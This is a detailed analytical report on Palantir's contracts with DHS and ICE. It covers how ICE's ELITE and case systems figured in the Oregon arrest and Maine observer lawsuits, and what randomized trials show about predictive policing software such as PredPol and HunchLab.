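On February 12, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security signed a five-year blanket purchase agreement with Palantir, capped at $1 billion. The agreement fixes terms in advance so that offices across the department can order licenses, maintenance and installation as needed. The official form, FPDS (2026), lists $0 obligated at signing.

The ceiling in such agreements is a spending limit, though headlines often treat it as the price. When the U.S. Army (2025) announced its own Palantir agreement, with a cap of $10 billion, it explained that the figure was a maximum and did not commit the government to any spending. A ceiling still has a practical effect, because Homeland Security can keep ordering from Palantir without inviting other bidders until the total reaches $1 billion.

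By May 28, 2026, the department had obligated $104.9 million under the agreement, about 10 percent of the ceiling, according to HigherGov. Using every option in the orders placed by then would bring their total to $186.2 million. Most of the obligated money went to one ICE order, worth $86.3 million for a single year. The order modernizes the case system for deportation work, according to its description on Voidly, a site that republishes USAspending data. Its term began on May 5, 2026, the day after the recorded end of the 2022 order, so it appears to continue that work. Five yearly orders of that size would cost about $430 million, less than half the ceiling.

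| Date | What ICE or its department agreed | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Order for case-management software | $95.9 million | Original ceiling |
| April 2025 | Modification for the ImmigrationOS prototype | $30 million | Initial funding |
| September 2025 | Modification renewing ImmigrationOS | $29.9 million | Value with all options |
| September 2025 | The 2022 order, including its changes | $159.4 million | New ceiling, with $139.3 million obligated |
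| February 2026 | Department-wide agreement | $1 billion | Ceiling, with nothing obligated at signing |
| May 2026 | ICE order under that agreement | $86.3 million | Obligated |

Adding any two rows of this table requires checking whether one contains the other. The last three rows, for example, list the ceiling for one purchase and both the ceiling and the obligation for another.

### "Full and open competition" with one bidder

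The official form for the billion-dollar agreement lists "Full and Open Competition" in one field and "Only One Source - Other" in another. It also gives the number of offers as both 999 and 1. All four entries are correct because they describe two different steps of the procurement.

Any qualified company can apply for a place on the GSA schedule, so the government classes the schedule as openly competed, and 999 is evidently the most offers that the field can hold. Homeland Security then made its purchase after considering one seller and receiving one offer. The form gives this purchase the same label as the schedule. Federal law supports this, since it treats purchases from GSA schedules as competitive procedures.

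OrangeSlices' *DHS OCIO inks $1 Billion BPA with Palantir* states more plainly, "This contract was not competed." Anyone searching the federal database for purchases without competition should therefore check the number of offers and the limited sources field as well as the label. The 2022 ICE order was also labeled "full and open" and also received one bid. The department issued a justification for choosing only Palantir, and GovDash's *Limited Sources Justification DHS Wide Palantir Blanket Purchase Agreement* listed the notice as active on May 14, three months after the signing.

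### How fast is spending growing?

The most widely cited totals come from #NoTechForICE's *The Tech Behind ICE*, a June 2026 study by Mijente, Just Futures Law and Surveillance Resistance Lab, three groups that campaign against surveillance and deportation. The study adds up the contracts that ICE and Customs and Border Protection have given to 11 technology companies since 2013. The yearly total doubled between 2024 and 2025 to just over $310 million, then reached $513 million partway through 2026, according to Akram-Boshar (2026), who covered the study for the news site Truthout. Much of the growth came from Palantir and from Anduril, which makes surveillance towers and drones for the border.

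Federal data support the study's Palantir figures. The groups counted $97 million from ICE to Palantir in 2026. Obligations on the 2022 order had reached $150.7 million by April 2026, according to Voidly (2026), $11.4 million more than in September. Adding the $86.3 million order from the new agreement gives $97.7 million. For 2025 the groups counted $81 million. The two ImmigrationOS modifications account for about $60 million of this, and a fifth of the original five-year order would add $19 million, for a similar total of about $79 million. These checks cover 19 percent of the study's 2026 total, so they don't show whether the groups counted the other ten companies equally well.

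The campaigners are less careful when they talk about the contract's ceiling. In an interview in *ICE and the Architecture of Authoritarianism* (Jackson, 2026), Paromita Shah, who co-wrote the study, described a billion-dollar contract with ICE for which competitive bidding "is not allowed". But the agreement is with the whole department, officials chose to limit the competition, and about nine-tenths of the ceiling was still unused in late May.

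Even the correct totals are hard to interpret. An agency records an obligation when it makes the commitment, so the $86.3 million counts entirely toward 2026, although it pays for work into May 2027. ICE's overall budget has also grown. EFF puts it at $28.7 billion for 2025, nearly three times the 2024 figure, which means it grew faster than spending on the 11 companies. Palantir's $81 million was about 0.3 percent of that budget. Software costs little compared with officers and detention beds, and its price is a poor measure of how much it influences where the officers go.

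### Why leaving gets harder

In 2019, ICE described its dependence on Palantir, a case of vendor lock-in, in some detail when it justified paying the company $49.9 million for another 42 months of case-management support.

ICE's *Limited-Sources Justification* explains that the case system was a version of Gotham that Palantir had adapted for HSI. Fixing or improving it required Gotham's source code, which Palantir owns and doesn't let resellers or partners use. ICE asked the market who else could do the job and received four responses, none of them adequate. Other companies had experience with similar systems, but because ICE had defined the job as maintaining Gotham, only Palantir, which controlled the code, could qualify.

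ICE compared the cost of keeping the system with the cost of buying another commercial product or building its own, and decided to keep it. This was partly because it had already spent a considerable sum and the system had been fully operational only since August 2017. The cost of replacing a working system is a good reason to keep it, though the money already spent is not. ICE also said that it had bought the connections to outside systems and the data storage separately so that more companies could compete for them, and that it might later buy the help desk separately too.

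By 2025 ICE was planning the next generation of the system. More than 50 companies responded to its inquiries, and several gave demonstrations. Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone* reports that ICE chose Palantir again because it promised to finish in 10 months, while rivals needed 18 to 24. ICE needed the new system by September 2026, so by mid-2025 the rivals had too little time. But ICE had held its first industry event in June 2023, and if it had signed a contract by September 2024, even a company that needed 24 months could have met the deadline.

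Kaseware, a competing maker of investigation software, filed a formal protest, which was dismissed on July 3, 2025. OrangeSlices' *Challengers Protest of DHS plans to sole source Investigative Case Management* cautions that a dismissal may only mean the agency changed its plans, so the outcome does not show that ICE was right. ICE went ahead with the purchase in June 2026, paying Palantir about $45.8 million to modernize the case system, according to Tang (2026), *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*. If Palantir's 10 months began then, they will end in April 2027, well after the deadline that had ruled out its rivals.

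### The visa-vetting system and RAVEn

In October 2026 ICE decided to move another system, the Visa Security Program Tracking System, onto Palantir's Foundry. The system holds the case records of the officials who screen visa applicants, and another company, Steampunk, runs it. In April ICE had forecast a competition for a five-year support contract worth $5 million to $10 million, and in May it issued an *RFI* (2026), a request for information from possible suppliers. It then canceled the competition in favor of Foundry, as Kimery reported in *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (2026).

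ICE's five-page justification, published on October 7, does not give a cost or schedule or explain why the agency chose Palantir, according to Tang. Steampunk received $1.65 million to keep the old system running for up to two years while ICE finds out which of its department's contractors can move the records to Palantir's platform. A company other than Palantir may therefore do that work, but once the records are on Palantir's platform, there will be a reason to move the next system that needs to exchange data with them there too.

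The records also have known faults. In 2022 the department's inspector general sampled 120 visa files and found that 13 lacked enough support for the analysts' conclusions. Failed data transfers had left some case notes incomplete. The inspector general made three recommendations, all still open in October 2026. Foundry can show where a record came from, but it cannot supply notes that never arrived. The justification doesn't mention checking the data after the move.

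ICE still has good reasons to consolidate. HSI had spent more than $150 million on its own analytics platform, RAVEn. According to Tang's account of an August 2026 inspector general report, agents in six of the 11 field offices examined had largely stopped using it, and the agency had begun to shut it down. Tang calls moving to a platform that already works "the sound engineering call". Competitive bidding did not prevent this outcome. HigherGov shows that three companies bid for RAVEn's main support order, which went to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and cost $70.3 million. Consolidation may also save money. The Army's agreement replaced 75 contracts, and the Army expects volume discounts and no more reseller fees.

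These savings are real, and agents who search fewer systems may make fewer mistakes. But the failure of one platform, RAVEn, doesn't show that ICE should stop comparing others with Palantir. The discounts also probably depend on whether the seller believes the customer could leave. A department that has publicly stated in writing that no other company can do the work has weakened its position in the next price negotiation.

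ICE had planned to buy $125 million of data and analytics services from Thomson Reuters without competition, but SamSearch, a site for government contractors, reported in 2026 that the agency had withdrawn the plan and would take bids. In September, *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported an award to the same company. If the contract covers the same work, ICE ended up with the supplier it had originally wanted. But rivals at least had a chance to bid, and this kind of data has several sellers, unlike a case system that an agency has customized for a decade.

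### What the records leave out

Sometimes a contract record is the first public sign that a system exists. Fortune (2025) learned from a contract posted on a government website that Palantir was building a tool for US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that handles green cards and citizenship. The tool, called VOWS, is meant to help detect sham marriages.

The records are much less informative about what a system does. The official form limits the description of a purchase to 250 characters, and Homeland Security used 176 of them for the billion-dollar agreement. Neither that description nor the one for the $86.3 million order mentions ELITE, the application that maps potential deportation targets. Data sources are usually missing too. One exception is a May 2026 ICE order for 25 licenses from the company Babel Street, along with links that feed location and identity data into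 ICE's case and analytics systems. USAspending shows $10.3 million obligated and $56.9 million if ICE takes every option. The record does not show whose locations the data covers or how Babel Street obtained them.

The number of licenses does not show how many searches users run, and the award data have no field for errors or results. Even if every figure in RAVEn's entry is accurate, none reveals that agents had stopped using the platform, which the public learned from the inspector general. The entries also omit contract terms, so readers cannot tell whether Palantir or ICE agreed to limits on use. Privacy assessments, which US law requires agencies to publish for systems like ELITE, are supposed to fill some of these gaps, but the government never published one for ELITE, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026).

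The United Kingdom requires more disclosure than the United States. Under its Procurement Act 2023, most public bodies must announce a contract awarded without competition before they sign it, whereas ICE announced the ImmigrationOS change six days after signing. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, British public bodies must also publish the contract, set performance targets and report on them every year. British readers are therefore more likely to see the limits on use and some of the results. The law allows exceptions for national security and commercial secrets, which can be large. When NHS England published its contract with Palantir for a health-data platform in 2023, before the new rules took effect, it blacked out text on most pages.

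## How does US immigration enforcement use these platforms?

Leaked documents and two lawsuits show some details of how ICE officers use the software that are missing from the purchase records. In Oregon, immigrants challenged warrantless arrests, and the officers had to explain under oath how they had chosen where to go. In Maine, residents sued after agents filmed them watching immigration operations and threatened to list them as domestic terrorists, and the evidence shows how a bystander can end up in a criminal investigator's files.

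### Four systems for two branches

HSI, ICE's investigative branch, keeps its cases in Investigative Case Management, or ICM. Agents can use it to search for people by hundreds of categories, including immigration status, country of origin, scars, tattoos and license plate reader data, according to a Wired article quoted by FlowingData, a data-visualization site. ICE training documents show that agents could use the older FALCON system to trace a person's route hour by hour from cell tower records.

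Palantir built both systems for investigators. Its work for ERO, the deportation branch, became public in April 2025, when reporters found the payments described in 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions*. ICE was paying to modify an existing database and search tool to allow "complete target analysis of known populations". Leaked internal Palantir messages described a six-month project to help find people flagged for deportation, according to 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*. In a notice published the same day as the leak, ICE called the project ImmigrationOS.

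The "known populations" are presumably people who already appear in government files. If so, someone who applied for asylum and reported every change of address is easier to target than someone who crossed the border unseen and never filled in a form.

Officers use an application called ELITE to look for people to arrest. It does much of what the six-month project was meant to do, but it is unclear from public records whether ICE considers it part of ImmigrationOS.

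| System | Main users | What they use it for | Known sources of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | HSI | Searching across cases and following links | Other government systems, commercial files, tips, agents' own uploads |
| ICM | HSI | Keeping cases and records on the people in them | Immigration, biometric and license plate data, among others |
| ImmigrationOS | ERO | Choosing people to deport and tracking departures | Data that ICE's existing Palantir software already took in |
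| ELITE | Officers planning arrests | Finding addresses and areas with many possible targets | Health Department addresses, immigration files, CLEAR, addresses from warrants and rap sheets |

In August, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* that procurement records show ICE plans to pay LexisNexis millions of dollars more for continued access to data that it can feed into a Palantir platform. The data will help ERO and other offices. ELITE's user guide already names CLEAR, the product of LexisNexis's main competitor, so ICE can compare what the two brokers have on the same person. If both list the same address, that may be weaker evidence than it looks, because both could have taken it from the same credit file.

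### What an officer sees in ELITE

The technology news site 404 Media revealed the ELITE application in January 2026 in an article titled *ELITE*, and published a version of the user guide later that month. An officer who selects a target on ELITE's map sees the person's dossier, with the address scored from 0 to 100. The score draws on data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

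Health records are a good source of addresses because people who rely on a public program have good reason to give it an address where they can get its letters. The use of these records for immigration enforcement is still in dispute in court.

The officer can narrow the map with filters or, as EFF noted, turn them off to show a whole dataset. Finding one named person takes the same data as surveying an area, so the officer's choice of filters largely determines whether the result is a visit to one person or a plan for a neighborhood.

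### From the map to a van in Woodburn

An officer identified by the Oregon court only as J.B. testified in 2025 about using ELITE to survey an area. His team had received a "verbal order to target eight arrests per day", according to Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony*. The judge overruled the government lawyer's objection to the word "quota". Homeland Security denies having arrest quotas, although Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, has publicly cited a national goal of 3,000 arrests a day.

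A daily arrest goal makes it more attractive to use ELITE to choose areas than to find named people. Suppose each visit to a named person has a 72 percent chance of finding him, as in the earlier example of a good match and a good address. A team would need about 11 visits to make eight arrests. If it instead goes where many possible targets live and arrests anyone it thinks is deportable, it may need only one stop.

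J.B., an officer, called the app Elite "kind of like Google Maps" and said it showed how many people with an "immigration nexus" were likely to be in an area. His team used it before watching an apartment complex in Woodburn, where many farmworkers live. Officers ran the license plates of vehicles in the area, stopped a van carrying farmworkers and detained seven people, according to Que Onda Magazine's *ICE Surveillance App and Arrest Targets Revealed in Oregon Lawsuit*. J.B. acknowledged that the app's information could be wrong.

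The team also used face recognition. On October 30, 2025, a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officer working with J.B. scanned a woman's face with a separate app called Mobile Fortify. The app returned two possible matches, and he testified that he "wasn't sure if it was her or not", The Daily Beast reported. The team wrote in its arrest records that she had entered the country unlawfully, but she had come on a valid visa that year. Officers took her to a detention center in Washington state, which released her the next day and left her to find her own way home. She became the lead plaintiff, under the initials M-J-M-A.

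Elite gave officers a rough count of people in an area. A license plate identifies a vehicle's registered owner, who may not be in the vehicle. The face scan produced two names for one woman. None of this information showed whether she was likely to escape, which the law requires officers to judge before arresting someone without a warrant.

Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that officers often skipped that judgment. On February 4, 2026, he ordered agents in Oregon to stop making warrantless arrests unless escape was likely (Rush, 2026, *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon*). In a longer opinion on February 27, he wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns they believed were home to farmworkers (quoted in Biometric Update). He concluded that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that ICE's arrests were unlawful. ICE denied having any pattern or practice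 of making such arrests.

On April 6, the government appealed in *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Yoder, 2026). The appeal also contests the judge's decision to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of a wider class. The Oregon case was still active in November.

### Specific people or a whole neighborhood

Palantir's statement that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people is consistent with the Oregon testimony. A map that shows enough specific people also shows which neighborhoods contain the most of them, and an officer can use it that way without changing the software. The two accounts differ mainly about whom the map includes. Palantir's examples, such as people with final removal orders, are people the government already has strong reasons to deport. Another officer in the Oregon case testified that a "nexus" could mean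 any history of contact with immigration officials, which would cover people with valid visas, green card holders and naturalized citizens.

In a hypothetical apartment complex with 300 residents, 90 have had some contact with the immigration system, and 15 of those have final removal orders. With a filter for removal orders, the map shows 15 people. Without it, the map shows 90, which makes the complex look like a much better place to make arrests. If ten residents picked at random leave in a van, on average three of them will have a "nexus" and 0.5 will have a removal order. The 90 marks accurately record past contact but give almost no information about who may be arrested.

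ELITE may also have mattered less than its critics suggest. Officers didn't need an app to know that farmworkers live in Woodburn. The software could have helped the team choose one complex, but the decision to arrest people other than named targets came from policy. ICE uses the term "collaterals" for deportable people whom officers come across while looking for somebody else. The Biden administration mostly ruled out arresting them, and the Trump administration allows it (The Washington Times, 2026). Kasubhai wrote that abuses "spike" when ICE shifts from pursuing specific individuals to sweeping for collaterals.

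Even so, a map that ranks places by the number of possible targets suits such a policy well. The sweep would have been harder to plan from a list of named people with removal orders. ICE could settle much of the argument by releasing the filter settings that J.B.'s team used that morning.

### What the arrest figures can show

ICE arrested more than 51,000 people in July 2026, Cox notes, or about 1,650 a day. That is 55 percent of Miller's goal. No source ties this total to ELITE or any other Palantir product, and the increase has other explanations. ICE has a much larger budget than before, the government now allows more kinds of arrest, and many of the July arrests took place at airports, where a map of home addresses is of little use.

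Testing the software's effect would require a comparison. For example, if some field offices received ELITE earlier than others, researchers could check whether arrests rose sooner in those offices and whether the people arrested there were more or less likely to have removal orders. Public totals do not separate arrests that began with an ELITE lead from other arrests.

There is similarly little evidence about whether the software leads officers to people with criminal records. ICE said that its January 2026 operation in Maine was arresting the "worst of the worst", but the vast majority of those it arrested had no criminal record, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). This could be because the targeting was poor, because officers arrested many people they had not been looking for, or because the agency wanted to arrest people without records. The Maine figure alone is not enough to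 tell which explanation is right, and it does not show that officers used ELITE to choose whom to arrest.

Mistaken arrests are just as hard to trace to a particular system. In M-J-M-A's case, the documented errors are an uncertain face match and a false statement about how she entered the country. ELITE may have helped bring officers to the area, but the evidence does not show that it misidentified her. The public evidence also does not connect any US citizen's detention to an ELITE lead. Such a detention is possible, however, because a naturalized citizen would still have an "immigration nexus" under the definition in the Oregon testimony.

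### Observers in the case system

Some people end up in these systems because they watched an arrest. *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports one couple's account. In January 2026 Xenia Pantos was driving to work in Portland, Maine, in a car that belonged to their spouse, Carly Williams. Pantos saw masked federal agents in the road and stopped for a few minutes to observe, staying at least 10 feet away. One agent was photographing another observer's license plate. Hours later a man who said he was from the Department of Homeland Security called Williams. He asked whether anybody else drove her car, and warned that people who did what Pantos had done were "getting added to a domestic terrorist watch list". The department declined to comment on the couple's account.

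In March the couple drove home from Quebec City in Pantos's car. A CBP officer pulled them aside, took their phones and keys for about an hour, and asked Williams for the registration of her own car, which they had not brought. He then asked her to describe the car and recite its plate number while he looked at a screen.

Pantos and Williams joined a lawsuit that two other Maine residents, Colleen Fagan and Elinor Hilton, had filed in February. Fagan recorded the agent who told her about a "nice little database". Hilton says an agent told her she would be on a domestic terrorist watch list if she kept coming, and said "we're going to come to your house later tonight". That quotation is from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a legal and advocacy group that represents the four residents.

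Law & Crime's *Empty threats* reported that the Justice Department, in its first response to the suit, conceded that officers had broken policy but called their threats "empty". The government said agents photographed people at Hilton's encounter, in case they had to investigate later, because they felt observers were crowding them and because a driver who ignored stoplights had followed them earlier. In March Judge John Woodcock declined to order emergency relief. He found the requested order "too broad and too vague" but said the case raised serious constitutional issues, according to WGAN's *Judge rejects emergency relief request from two Maine woman suing DHS*.

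The government then had to hand over documents and let its agents be questioned. On October 2, the plaintiffs used that evidence to ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that would last while the case continues. According to Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), the man who called Williams was an agent identified as J.C., and a classification he had entered for her in an investigative database led to the stop at the border. The plaintiffs want the court to have Williams's records archived in ICM, which Palantir built, and in TECS, the database that CBP officers consult when travelers arrive.

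This would explain the officer's questions in March. It also means the record was about Williams, although it was Pantos who had stopped that morning. A license plate identifies a car's owner, so an agent who starts from a plate is likely to open a file on the owner, whoever was driving. Neither spouse had been arrested.

In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, Kimery (2026) generalizes from the Maine records, arguing that ICE's data on its case subjects can pass into CBP's screening. Palantir is expanding case management, biometrics and analytics for ICE in a "lakehouse", a store that keeps raw files and organized tables together. More programs will therefore be able to use a record like Williams's, and their users will know less about how it began.

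The plaintiffs say that J.C. tried and failed to create the same kind of record for Hilton, and that he classified other observers at her encounter for being "professional protestors". They also say agents routinely collected images of observers' faces and license plates. In June, according to the motion, an agent drove ahead of Hilton to the address on her driver's license and stopped in front of the house. The agent had evidently looked her up, but the plaintiffs' account does not show which system he used.

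The central dispute is whether this was policy. When one team reported what it was doing with observers, the operation's command center replied, "Take em home." The witness the department chose to testify on its behalf said that agents who lead observers to their homes are acting within their scope, and that threatening to designate somebody a domestic terrorist could be an appropriate technique. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the department's earlier claim that the threats were contrary to policy. But it comes from the plaintiffs' excerpts, and they have so far been able to examine only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine.

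### A record without a database

Homeland Security maintains that it runs "NO database of 'domestic terrorists'". Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, told Congress in February that there was no database tracking United States citizens. In an April letter to 12 Democratic members, which Joffe-Block obtained, he wrote that ICE had no database of citizens who protest against it and that the department had no "separate, standalone database" of people whom agents encountered but did not arrest. But ICE treats information from such encounters "as an official government record". At protests that involved alleged crimes, it has collected biographic and biometric information about people it suspected.

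All of that can be true even if the record on Williams exists. ICE can keep a file on an observer in a case system built for smugglers and traffickers, without a separate database of protesters. Scarlet Kim, an ACLU lawyer who represents observers in Memphis and Minneapolis, pointed out that Lyons had not denied putting the information into existing databases. Palantir's denial of involvement in a protester database leaves the same possibility open, since an agent can add an observer to ICM without the company's help.

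The government has a legitimate reason to keep some of these records. Assaulting an officer is a crime, and investigators may need to identify a suspect who was not arrested at the scene. Lyons wrote that ICE collects information on people "reasonably believed" to be involved in or directly supporting violations of federal law, and that it also collects information to protect officers and buildings. But officials have defined threats broadly. Kristi Noem, who was Homeland Security secretary until 2026, called videotaping agents during operations "violence". If agents take that view, almost any observer counts as a threat.

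In January 2026 an official sent some agents temporarily assigned to Minneapolis a memo with a broad request to collect license plates, identifications and images of protesters and "agitators". A letter from the office of Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, quotes the memo's instruction to "capture it all in one consolidated form". Markey objected that the memo did not require any sign of criminal conduct. Information on a standard form is also much easier to load into a case system than handwritten notes.

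ICE told lawmakers that nominations to the government's main terrorist watch list go through an established review process. In a later letter, Senator Markey's office criticized this answer as sidestepping the question. The Maine evidence suggests why the answer is incomplete. One agent apparently classified Williams on his own, and his entry was enough to get her stopped at the border, even though nobody has shown that she was ever on the watch list.

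### Where the lawsuits stand

Other plaintiffs are trying to find out how common such records are. FIRE, a free-speech organization, announced in May that it was suing for documents about a possible protester database. The Intercept (2026) filed a similar suit in New York in June, after Homeland Security acknowledged its requests but produced nothing. In July, advocates sued the department under federal privacy law, alleging that it had secretly collected personal data on people who document ICE operations (Wilkins, 2026, *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers*).

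The Intercept also cited an observer who swore that the government revoked her Global Entry and TSA PreCheck, two programs for faster airport screening, three days after she encountered immigration officials. The timing is suspicious, and a CBP record like Williams's could explain the revocation, but no source ties it to ICM or any other Palantir product.

In Maine, the government has asked the court to dismiss the case. Protect Democracy's page on the suit, *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), lists filings through October 16 but no ruling on that request or on the injunction. On October 23, the Portland Press Herald asked the court to unseal the evidence. Much of it remains secret or heavily redacted, as do the government's reasons for the secrecy, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for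 transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026). The redacted passages include the label that J.C. gave Williams.

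## Does predictive policing work?

ELITE's map shows where people in government files probably live now. Predictive policing uses past records to forecast crimes, including where they will occur and who will be involved. Forecasts about places and scores for people use different data, and their errors harm different people. A wrong forecast about a place sends a patrol car to a quiet block for a while, but a wrong score can bring officers to the door of someone who has done nothing.

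### How PredPol ranked city blocks

PredPol, a California company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold the best-known forecasts of where crime would happen. Its software divided a city into squares 150 meters on a side and ranked them every day by expected crime, using only the type, time and address of past crimes.

The method comes from earthquake science. A large earthquake makes aftershocks more likely nearby for a while, and burglars often return to a street soon after a successful break-in there. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the formula, a type that statisticians call a self-exciting point process:

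λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in square n at time t. The background rate, μₙ, reflects how much crime the square has had over the past year. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the square, which happened at time tᵢ. On average, each crime triggers θ further crimes, and ω sets how fast the boost fades. The software estimates these values by repeatedly working out which of the year's crimes probably followed from an earlier one.

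Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Square A has a background rate of 0.03 crimes a day and no recent crime. Square B has a background rate of 0.01, but it had burglaries one day ago and three days ago. The first burglary adds 0.018 and the second 0.015, so B's rate is 0.043 and it ranks above A. If no more crimes occur for a week, the two boosts shrink to 0.009 and 0.007, B's rate falls to 0.026, and A ranks above B again.

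Even at 0.043 crimes a day, B would average only one crime every 23 days, and an officer who spent a whole day there would see no crime about 96% of the time.

In practice the background rate seems to have mattered more than the aftershocks. In one Los Angeles division, 97 percent of the software's squares reappeared the next day and 62 percent were still on the list a month later. Only 27 percent of the human analyst's choices reappeared the next day.

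### How often the forecasts were right

Mohler and colleagues first measured each forecast's accuracy when it wasn't guiding patrols, because officers sent to the right place might deter the predicted crimes. In two divisions of Kent Police in England, the software and a police analyst each picked 20 squares for every 12-hour shift over 58 days, and patrol officers saw neither list. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers counted each method's hits only on days when officers had the other method's map. The table shows the share of crimes of the chosen types that occurred in the chosen squares.

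| Division | Share of land in the squares | Software | Analyst | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, and it saved the Kent analyst three to four hours of work a day. The very simple method of picking the squares with the most crime in the previous seven days also did fairly well, predicting 2.9 percent of crime in Southwest, more than the analyst did. The trial did not test the accuracy of a list of the squares with the most crime over the past year, although the software had a year of data. Since the software kept picking the same places, such a list might have been nearly as accurate.

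*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023), published by the American technology news site The Markup, examined 23,631 forecasts that the company made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. It included only forecasts for places that police did not patrol at the time, so patrols could not have deterred the predicted crimes. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the software and had dropped it.

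The two findings are compatible because a forecast of a rare event can beat chance and still be wrong nearly every time. In the company's own trial in Southwest, the software correctly predicted 46 crimes across up to 4,680 squares. By The Markup's measure, that is a success rate of about 1 percent, not far above Plainfield's. The Plainfield rate alone doesn't show whether the software beat chance there, since randomly chosen squares would also have had a low success rate.

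A competing product, HunchLab, drew on many more kinds of information, including housing, income, bus stops and the day of the week. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) had it pick three 500-by-500-foot squares for every police district and eight-hour shift. In five districts where police did not see its choices, the squares contained on average between 18 and 33 percent of the property crime that the best possible three squares would have contained. These averages exclude the roughly 40 percent of shifts in which the district had no property crime. The researchers had also put the software at a disadvantage, for instance by making it pick squares in quiet districts.

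The place forecasts were better than chance and, in the trials that compared them, better than a trained analyst with a map, but almost every individual forecast was wrong. A forecast gives an officer slightly more reason to patrol the chosen square than to patrol elsewhere, but no reason to suspect any particular person there.

### Whether crime fell

Between November 2011 and January 2013, the Los Angeles trial also gave the maps to patrol officers in three divisions. Each day a random draw decided whether a division's officers got the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time. Over 510 days of data, Mohler and colleagues found that patrols guided by the software reduced crime by 7.4 percent, while patrols guided by analysts had no statistically significant effect.

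The 7.4 percent figure comes from comparing each day's crime with the minutes officers spent in the squares. On days when software chose the squares, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58. On days when analysts chose the squares, the reduction was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

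Officers were randomly assigned a map each day, but they had more time to spend in its squares when there was little crime, because they went there between calls. Low crime may therefore explain some of the link between more patrol and less crime. Comparing software days with analyst days avoids this problem and shows almost no difference in crime. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 without it.

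The estimated effect of patrol was larger on software days by about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The trial does not rule out a benefit of a few percent, which would be hard to detect in so few days. It is much weaker evidence than its headline figure makes it seem. Two of the paper's seven authors founded PredPol, three more sat on its board of advisors, and the remaining two worked for the police forces that tested it.

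CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating anti-crime programs, describes the 7.4 percent figure as a reduction compared with patrols based on analysts' maps, but in the paper it is a reduction compared with no patrol of the squares.

In 2012 police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested crime forecasts against ordinary crime maps. Three districts received forecasts of the 400-foot squares most likely to have a property crime in the coming month, and three comparable districts sent officers to places where property crimes had recently clustered. Both groups had money for overtime. RAND, an American research organization, evaluated the trial and found no statistically significant difference in crime between the groups.

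Despite the average result, property crime in two of the forecast districts, which shared a commander, fell 35 percent a month relative to their comparison districts during the first four months. Officers there stopped people in the marked squares for minor violations or suspicious behavior and asked them about local property crime. They searched people who had warrants or serious records. The monthly hours officers put in fell by more than 60 percent over the trial, and the drop in crime did not last. The third district used different tactics, put in fewer hours and saw no significant change. RAND could not tell whether the early drop came from the tactics or from the effort, and six districts are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. RAND estimated that the forecast districts spent 6 to 10 percent less than the others.

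The 2015 Philadelphia experiment is the most careful of the three because it varied what officers did with the forecasts. Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard about the forecast squares at the start of their shift. In the second, a marked car patrolled the squares full time, and in the third, an unmarked car did. The control group policed as usual. One three-month phase covered property crime and a later one covered violent crime.

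Property crime in and around the squares was 31 percent lower in the districts that used marked cars than in the control districts. This difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from a 73 percent drop to a 78 percent rise. Neither of the other methods helped. In the violent-crime phase, violence was higher in districts that only told their officers about the squares than in the control group. CrimeSolutions calls that increase statistically significant, but it was not significant in the researchers' own analysis, and the counts were very small.

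Even if the property result is real, it is small in absolute terms. The five control districts had 68 property crimes in the equivalent areas during the phase, or about 14 each, so a 31 percent cut would be about four crimes per district. A district would have to dedicate a car to the squares for about 700 hours to achieve that. A success also would not have shown that the software was necessary, because no group patrolled places chosen in some other way. Earlier research had found that concentrating police on small high-crime areas tends to reduce crime, and a review that Ratcliffe and colleagues cite found notable reductions in 80 percent of such efforts.

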